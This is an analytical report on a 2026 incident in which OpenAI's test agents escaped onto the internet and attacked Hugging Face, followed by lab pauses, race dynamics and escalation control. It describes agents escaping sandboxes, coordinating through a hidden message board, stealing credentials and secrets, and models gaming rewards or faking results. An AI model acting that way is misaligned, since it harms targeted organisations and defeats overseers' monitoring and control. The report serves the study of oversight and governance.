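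| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were the likely source and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

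### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI staff had two weeks to step in between the alert of 27 June and the agents' first extraction of data from Hugging Face. Staff correctly linked the alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using an internal server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

After the crash on 4 July, staff took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and repaired the flaws they had found. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had used a different flaw to get back on the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. The repairs dealt with the flaws agents had already used, but nobody had established whether the agents would look for others.

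Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. The attacking agents belonged to later runs, and most used a model that had trained while an earlier message board was available. A longer stop would have helped only if staff had used it to find out why agents were communicating.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The May and June observations concerned the same behaviour that later led to the attack, although hindsight makes the signals look clearer than they were.

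### What each company knew

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model was behind it. The company had already reported the attack to law enforcement. Its own response was defensive. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials.

Neither company describes considering a counterattack. The agents had worked through other organisations' systems, according to a Hugging Face reconstruction quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), so a counterattack might well have hit the wrong target. One of these systems belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Snowden had warned of the same danger in automated cyber retaliation.

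When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it thought it might be a victim. Three days later, while investigating a separate alert about its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because an attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. If the companies had compared technical evidence on 17 July, they might have made the connection sooner, though Hugging Face may not have found the server name by then.

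OpenAI (2026) gave its monitoring too much credit when it wrote in its first public statement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the later report, the alert concerned attacks on OpenAI's own systems, and staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at first.

Several things probably kept OpenAI and Hugging Face cooperating. Hugging Face had not publicly blamed anyone, so it had no accusation to withdraw or defend. The attack was over by the time the companies identified its source, and OpenAI admitted its role within a day. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to its models for defensive work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, but in OpenAI's own announcement, where criticism was unlikely to appear.

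Schneier suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model might have caused an international crisis. That is speculation, but some of the conditions that helped in July would have been missing. A government might not believe that a foreign company's software had attacked by accident during a test. Hugging Face left the question of blame open for four days, which might be difficult for a government under pressure to name the attacker.

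Safeguards on commercial AI models also delayed Hugging Face's investigation. It sent the agents' commands to these models to work out what the agents had done, but the safeguards blocked the requests because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and says it then finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It advises testing and approving a suitable model before an incident.

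### Time to detect, attribute, decide and notify

The two companies lost time at different steps.

| Step | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Probably about two days after the first theft of data | Eight days, through an alert about its own network |
| Attribute | Did not know which model was responsible on 16 July | About one day after the alert |
| Decide | Had begun containment before OpenAI identified itself | About five and a half hours from the alert to stopping the first runs |
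| Notify | Public disclosure on 16 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |

Detection took up most of OpenAI's time. Its staff told Hugging Face the same day they suspected a connection. Hugging Face was faster, but the agents spread through its systems over a weekend. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests its weekend cover had been too slow.

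At OpenAI on 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained control of more of OpenAI's machines. Staff needed some of that time to find out which test was responsible, but the agents could keep working while staff investigated.

Anthropic may have taken longer to detect its incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner's test environment had an internet connection that should have been closed. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests dated back to April, so the earliest incident may have gone unnoticed for about three months.

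Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search that found Anthropic's incidents, so the search and the decision to publish took at most nine days. Anthropic was reading records of its own models and did not have to trace an unknown attacker. Before then, it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had finished. OpenAI's prompt disclosure helped Anthropic detect a problem that Anthropic's own checks had missed.

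The government took far longer to learn of an incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The access happened on 18 June, and the government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. The dates don't show how much of that time went on detecting the access and how much on deciding to notify the government. If most of it went on detection, better monitoring would have shortened the delay, whereas a delay in deciding to notify would call for a reporting deadline.

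### Who can stop and restart work at OpenAI

On 27 June, on-call staff had to decide whether to stop a test. Decisions about a whole model go to more senior people. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI safety leaders, assesses models against the framework and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees this work.

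In August OpenAI applied the framework to Astra, a new model that was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. Based on a few days of tests and expert assessments, the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

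OpenAI announced this the next day and slowed Astra's development. The framework required that response, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

This was much quicker than the response to the agents' earlier behaviour. OpenAI had agreed beforehand on what would trigger a slowdown with Astra, and did not need proof that the model was dangerous. The staff who saw the June alert had to judge for themselves whether it justified stopping a test. The comparison is imperfect because they were dealing with one unexpected alert, while OpenAI was already testing Astra for this danger.

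OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a wider pause. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was OpenAI's first pause in development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, but its later account says the pause followed the incident and gave the company time to secure its training systems.

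OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company first put new safety and security requirements in place, and some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. The requirements announced earlier that month included stronger isolation from the internet, automated monitoring and more evidence that models behave as intended. *Path to Astra* does not name the person or committee that approved the restart, or specify what standard the evidence had to meet.

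On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Part of its evidence was a simulation that gave models tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried.

That is a large improvement, but tests without a single attempt cannot rule out rare failures. If a model makes no attempt in n independent tests, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), so 3,000 clean tests would leave a rate of one in 1,000 possible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and a rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 20 attempts in 20,000 runs. Models may also behave differently in a simulation.

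The Associated Press reported in September that, after the restart, OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The release check therefore did stop a new model, although OpenAI was again judging its own evidence.

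### Anthropic's stops and restarts

After its July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It restarted the internal tests after moving high-risk ones to stronger isolation and adding software that blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers had to commit to similar practices, including checking before each test that the internet connection is closed.

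Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments (the sets of tasks in which models learn) for several weeks. Most had resumed by 31 August, but some were still waiting for human review and others for a new version of the monitoring software. Anthropic described these conditions in some detail in its post but did not say which executive or committee decided that they had been met.

Anthropic had used delay in this way before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. The pause was useful because staff spent it checking. They flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn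 by cheating, and teams had to fix each one before it could return.

Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its software as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. Anthropic later acknowledged that the checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour as severe as that in the incidents, so waiting longer for the same checks would probably not have helped.

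### Whether people could have kept up

During the attack on Hugging Face, the agents moved faster than either company could respond. They first extracted data at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and about eleven and a half hours later they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Nobody at OpenAI knew this was happening. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply after many agents' runs ended on the morning of 12 July, partly because the remaining agents had learned little about the scorer. On OpenAI's side, the attack slowed because of how the test was set up, not because anyone decided to stop it.

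OpenAI's new monitoring rules are meant to involve people much earlier. Software monitors the models' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

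An hour would have been fast enough in July if the software had detected the problem. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents had been on the internet for three days by then, but the company made the claim after it knew what to look for.

False alarms could also make the rule hard to follow. If the software wrongly flagged one run in 500, a test with 20,000 runs would produce 40 false alarms. A team that handled them one at a time, spending 30 minutes on each, would need 20 hours. It would have to pause many harmless runs or start dismissing alerts quickly, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to cut it back.

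Almost all the evidence about decisions inside these companies comes from the companies themselves. Wijk and colleagues independently investigated what the agents did, though OpenAI could redact non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The period they agreed to cover formally began on 26 June, but nearly all their data came from that week in July, and OpenAI's response was outside the scope of their investigation. They therefore did not test OpenAI's account of why staff let the June run continue or of how the company identified its agents in July. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and acknowledge that it made errors and could have misled them.

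The known cases may also be unusual. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack when OpenAI found the connection, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack itself secret. A company that discovers an incident nobody else has noticed has more freedom to delay or say nothing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

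## How rivalry puts pressure on approval gates at AI developers and in governments

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 while competitors were free to continue. Approval takes time, and a company that waits for it in a close race may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Governments competing over AI face a similar temptation to skip approval, and they can also use force.

### A six-week lead

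Suppose a developer is six weeks ahead of its only rival. A safety review that only the leader carries out uses up some of that lead, while equal reviews at both companies leave it unchanged. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

| What the companies do | Leader's position afterwards |
|---|---|
| Neither reviews | 6 weeks ahead |
| Only the leader reviews, for 4 weeks | 2 weeks ahead |
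| Only the leader reviews, for 8 weeks | 2 weeks behind |
| Both review for 8 weeks | 6 weeks ahead |
| Both promise 8 weeks, but the leader skips its review | 14 weeks ahead |
| Both promise 8 weeks, but the rival skips its review | 2 weeks behind |

The last two rows show why an agreement might not hold. Either company gains eight weeks on the other by secretly skipping its review.

Reviews also have benefits. A serious accident at one company could bring investigations and restrictions on both, so suppose each 8-week review is worth five weeks of lead to each of them. Compared with a world without reviews, a developer's gain in weeks is then:

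| | Rival reviews | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reviews | 10 | −3 |
| Developer skips | 13 | 0 |

A developer is three weeks better off skipping the review, whatever its rival does. But if both skip it, each gains nothing, instead of the ten weeks it would gain if both reviewed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A quicker review could avoid it. If a review took only four weeks and brought the same benefit, a developer would gain a week by reviewing even if its rival did not. Rivalry mainly threatens long reviews and those that mostly benefit people outside the company.

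Verification changes the calculation. Suppose the rival abandons its own review as soon as it catches the developer cheating, which leaves the developer with 0 instead of 13. If d is the chance of getting caught, cheating pays only when:

(1 − d) × 13 > 10, or d < 23%

An inspector who would catch one cheat in four is therefore enough to deter cheating. If the rival finds out only halfway through, the chance of detection has to reach 46%, because the rival has already lost four weeks and completed half a review, and the cheat still gains 6.5. False accusations also do harm, because they can end reviews that both companies were carrying out honestly.

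### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

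The new policy makes delay depend on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

| What Anthropic believes | What it promises | Effect with a six-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until its lead is no longer significant | Probably none, because the rival will soon have one |
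| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good | Depends on strong evidence about every competitor |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | No promise to delay |

In a close race, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful. If there were five competitors and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting such evidence about each, it would have a 33% chance of getting it about all five. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

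If every developer made the promise in the second row, either of two outcomes could persist. Developers that started out careful would keep each other careful, but if none had strong measures at the start, the promise would not require anyone to delay.

The policy does tighten one approval requirement in response to rivalry. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the company's risk reports. If the company justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks from other developers' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Outside reviewers have 30 days to comment on some reports, but the policy does not yet require them to finish before the board's review.

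Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's view that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". An insider who pushed for the change writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. So the old promise was weaker than many people thought. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and it still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

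### Amodei's call for coordinated pacing

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the whole field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to study for such behaviour. He argues that even an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

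His plan starts with placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. In the example above, such evaluators could notice a skipped review early, when catching it has the most effect. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. Of the other two steps, one is for companies in democratic countries to adopt common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the other is to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

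An agreement between companies to slow down may be illegal, because competition law generally restricts deals between rivals to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent even a verified pause, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes similar worries inside the companies. Amodei wanted antitrust waivers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to admit evaluators but saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace, while the investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives.

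Equal delays keep companies in the same order, so they suit the one in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was in the lead and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that China's Global Times made a similar complaint about countries, calling the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

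These objections explain why a follower might refuse equal reviews that would make both sides safer. A follower who expects to overtake the leader soon has even more reason to refuse. The objections do not show that the plan would fail to reduce risk.

Companies also need a common measure of what they are limiting. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross set capability thresholds. The measure would rely partly on perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, and OpenAI left open how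 anyone would enforce the limits.

OpenAI cited its September pause as evidence for common standards, because the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. The top-right cell of the second table shows this situation, in which a company reviews and its rival may not.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The same day, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay of at least six weeks "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead and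 an eighth of a 12-month one.

A delay also sets a developer back further when progress is fast. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have the year before.

Nothing in the February policy clearly required this delay, so Anthropic's behaviour does not fit the simple model in which a company always skips a review that sets it back. The delay may have reduced Anthropic's lead by less than six weeks. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), smaller research projects continued, and the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work. A good reputation also has commercial value. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that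 rivals often copy a safety practice once they learn it has helped Anthropic recruit people.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. It adds that Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October about a delay of "more than a month", and that finished products kept appearing on schedule. The author accepts that something was probably delayed, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

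Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic wants other companies to slow down too. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend. A company with a six-week lead, as in the example, would still be ahead after two weeks, but it could lose that lead over 60 to 90 days (about nine to 13 weeks) unless rivals also waited. This comparison overstates the disadvantage of waiting, because the company could still sell the model and use it for safety research in the meantime.

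Even a careful leader may speed up the race. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but believes that a leader has more influence on others' safety practices. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that this influence doesn't justify the acceleration if the industry's best practices are still far from adequate, especially as Amodei accepts that a company can exert some influence from second place. They disagree about how much safety the leader's example adds compared with how much time its progress takes away, and nobody has measured either.

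### From a commercial race to a crisis between states

A race between companies becomes a crisis between states if a government thinks a rival's AI project threatens its basic interests and that it has little time to respond. That government may not know how far along the project is. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore disagree about which is stronger, and both might expect to win a war. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks.

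Fear of falling behind also puts a deadline on decisions. If AI systems started to improve themselves quickly, a state might expect a small disadvantage to become permanent within months. It could then prefer a confrontation now to a weaker position later. This is closer to the motive for preventive war than to fear of an imminent attack, and a government could have this motive even if its nuclear forces were secure.

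There are good reasons to doubt this is happening already. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They also report arguments that spies could quickly erase a lead, and that new ideas take time to pass through procurement and production. AI could even help monitor arms control agreements. But politicians who describe AI as a race that only one country can win may make a crisis more likely even if they are wrong.

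### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence that might keep such a race under control. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The argument has four premises:

1. A state would see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival, because the rival might use the system to dominate it or might lose control of the system.
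2. The state could discover the bid before it succeeded.
3. It could then damage the project, for example with a cyberattack.
4. The rival would expect this and avoid projects likely to provoke it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It adds that the threat of sabotage alone might make countries police themselves.

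The proposal depends heavily on the second and third premises. Suppose a successful project would gain a state G and a sabotaged one would cost it C. If s is the chance of sabotage, the state holds back only when:

s × C > (1 − s) × G, or s > G/(G + C)

If a state would gain three times as much from success as it would lose from sabotage, the chance that sabotage succeeds, s, must be above 75% to deter it. The opponent must notice the project, recognise it as dangerous, approve an attack in time and carry it out. If each step has an independent 70% chance of success, s is only 24%. For s to reach 75%, each step would need a chance of about 93%. A lower s would still deter a state that had much more to lose, for instance because it expected sabotage to lead to war.

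Governments would have serious difficulty detecting a rival's progress in AI. If outsiders cannot confirm when Anthropic starts a training run, a foreign government would have to find out through spying, and a software improvement might leave no visible trace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect espionage to provide much of this information and suggest inspections to supplement it. The large data centres that advanced AI currently needs are hard to hide, but seeing one does not reveal what is being trained there.

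It is also unclear which AI advances would cross a government's red line. A test explosion is easy to recognise, but a company may improve its models every week without any one step looking like a bid for dominance. A government that sets its red line too low threatens war over ordinary commercial research, and one that sets it too high may notice the threat too late. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states make the steps of escalation clear to each other in advance. This would help, but two rivals with different estimates of the danger might still disagree about whether someone had crossed the line.

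Relying on sabotage to stop a rival's AI project creates time pressure that nuclear deterrence largely avoids. A state with a second-strike capability can wait until it is attacked before it retaliates, but sabotage has to happen before the project succeeds. A government that feared missing that deadline might approve an attack on weak evidence or delegate the decision in advance. The rival would have a reason to finish quickly and in secret.

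A state may treat the disabling of a data centre as an act of war and retaliate, particularly if people die or the centre also serves hospitals and banks. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests building data centres away from cities. It rejects the broader charge that its plan invites attacks, saying that it describes a dynamic that may soon exist between major powers, and that discussing nuclear deterrence was not a call for nuclear war either. It argues that a carefully maintained regime could discourage dangerous projects without escalation. This answers the accusation of warmongering, but it leaves open whether governments would maintain the regime carefully in a crisis. The Cold War is limited evidence here, because nuclear deterrence did not require states to keep attacking or threatening each other's laboratories while research continued.

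### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can also face a deadline from its own government. In early 2026 the US defence department wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Amodei and demands agreement by the evening of 27 February |
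| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth says he will label the company a supply-chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues |
| 26 March | A federal judge in California temporarily blocks the government's measures |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a separate designation |

The department gave Anthropic three days in order to force an answer, and it could have extended that deadline, unlike a missile's flight time. Both sides already understood the disagreement, so neither lacked information that another week would have supplied. More time might have allowed a compromise on wording, but it could also have prolonged a dispute about principle.

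Rivalry weakened Anthropic's position, because a government that can turn to another supplier loses less when one company refuses. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the night the deadline expired, though it said the agreement had similar limits. The courts provided a slower check. The California ruling came 27 days after the deadline, and by then customers had already had to decide whether to keep working with Anthropic.

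Anthropic and the government continued to both cooperate and clash after the confrontation. In June, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company reportedly had engineers working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. Late on a Friday afternoon that same month, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, citing national security without specifying the concern.

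### Exercises on AI crises

Exercises can show where officials might get stuck in a future crisis. In the RAND exercise by Smith and colleagues, players acted as senior American officials responding to a large cyberattack that involved AI. They had to decide what to do before they knew who or what was responsible. A hostile state, a criminal group and an AI system that had escaped control would each call for a different response. Officials could approve repairs to power or communications networks without knowing who or what was responsible, but they needed to know this before retaliating against a foreign government.

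A government could approve defensive measures in advance and require slower approval for any action aimed at another country. Hugging Face did much the same in July, when it closed the flaws in its systems before it knew whose agents had attacked it.

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the AI race, teams play governments and AI companies and choose how to spend their resources over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games played over four years. It reports that races tended to be destabilising, that companies' interests often conflicted with their governments', and that avoiding catastrophe usually depended on cooperation between players with strong reasons to compete.

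These observations come from the people who ran the games, and a game's rules influence what its players do. Players who know they are in a game about an AI race may also race more readily than real executives, who could lose their jobs or their companies.

The number of games also matters. If none of four independent groups makes a particular mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 53% (at 95% confidence). With no mistakes among 43 groups, that limit falls to about 7%. A single exercise can show that a problem is possible, such as officials not knowing who has the authority to shut down a data centre, but not how often it would occur. Testing whether slower approval would have led to a better outcome requires other groups to play the same scenario with different approval rules.

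### What carries over from nuclear crises

Reciprocal fear also applies to companies. A developer may cut a review short because it expects its rival to do the same, even if both would prefer to take longer. A second, independent source of information is useful here too. An evaluator inside a company can check the company's claims about a review, much as radar can check a satellite warning.

The idea of second-strike confidence applies less well to AI companies. Security does make waiting easier, since a company with loyal customers and plenty of money can fall a few weeks behind without serious harm. But losing a lead rarely destroys a company quickly, and the company can still release its own model after a rival does. Executives therefore have less reason than nuclear commanders to treat a delay of a few weeks as a threat to survival. They might see it differently if they believed that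 the first company to automate its own research would stay ahead permanently.

Deterrence by retaliation does not apply to companies, because a developer cannot lawfully sabotage a competitor that skips a review, though it can go to a court or a regulator. Two companies in the same country, unlike two states, are subject to an authority that can order both to stop. A national rule can therefore solve the six-week problem between American developers while leaving it unsolved between the United States and China.

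## Which pauses, communication channels and agreements slow escalation

No authority can order two states to stop, so they can slow escalation only through an agreement or through steps that one of them takes alone. The main proposals differ in what triggers them, who has to act and what they delay.

| Measure | Trigger | Who must act | What it delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause | Fighting reaches a set level | Both sides' forces | Further attacks |
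| Hotline or incident channel | Either government sends a message | Officials on both sides | Nothing directly, but it can give a reason to wait |
| Rules for encounters | Forces meet at sea or in the air | Crews and commanders on both sides | Nothing, but they ban moves that look like an attack |
| Promise of human control | Somebody considers using nuclear weapons | Each state's leaders | A launch, until a person decides |
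| Giving up launch on warning | Sensors report an attack | One government | Retaliation, until warheads land |
| Limits on automated systems | A system reaches its limit | The force that owns it | Further automatic attacks |

### What happens when an exchange halts trading

Stock exchanges offer the best data on automatic pauses, because they can halt all trading at once and they record every trade. In the flash crash of 2010, share prices never fell far enough to trigger the market-wide halt, so American exchanges lowered the thresholds. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

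The 7% threshold halted trading on four days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges and trading firms, found that prices were less volatile after each halt and concluded that the halts helped. The evidence for this is weak. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the market's opening, when prices are usually most volatile, so volatility might have fallen anyway. On all four days, the index also fell further after trading resumed.

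The prospect of a trading halt can speed up selling. Investors who fear that they will soon be unable to sell try to get out first, which pushes the price closer to the threshold that triggers the halt and gives others a reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model it mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. They also examined trading in E-mini futures between 2013 and 2020, according to Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Trading grew heavier and prices swung more when the market approached a threshold, as the model predicts. Bad news could explain some of this without a magnet effect, because it makes people sell and also pushes the price toward the threshold.

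In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading across the market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, its first day, the market fell 5%, paused, reopened and took seven minutes to reach 7%. On 7 January it passed both thresholds again, and the session lasted about half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule that day. Kim, Suardi and Zhao conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

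The two Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart. Anyone still holding shares after the first pause knew that a small further fall would lock them in until the next day. Something similar happened on American exchanges in October 1997, when trading halted after falls of 4.5% and 7.2%. The MWCB Working Group reports a belief that such low, closely spaced thresholds may have added to the selling.

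Researchers disagree about how common the magnet effect is. The Working Group found no sign of it at 7% or 13%, and notes that on 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07% and recovered without reaching 7%. The WFE, the exchanges' trade association, reports that traders held back just before the halts that month. Both groups have an interest in defending halts. Hui Chen, one of the researchers behind the model, told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of malfunction before those halts and probably would have been fine without them. He recommends wider thresholds in markets that normally move a lot, and triggers based on signs of disorder as well as price.

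Pauses in a single company's shares give better evidence because there are far more of them. Comparing shares that paused with shares that didn't would be misleading, since only shares already in trouble pause. *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) avoids this problem by using the Tokyo exchange, which sets its price limits in yen. A limit of 30 yen, for example, is 3% of a 1,000-yen share but only 2% of a 1,500-yen share, so the same percentage fall can pause one and not the other.

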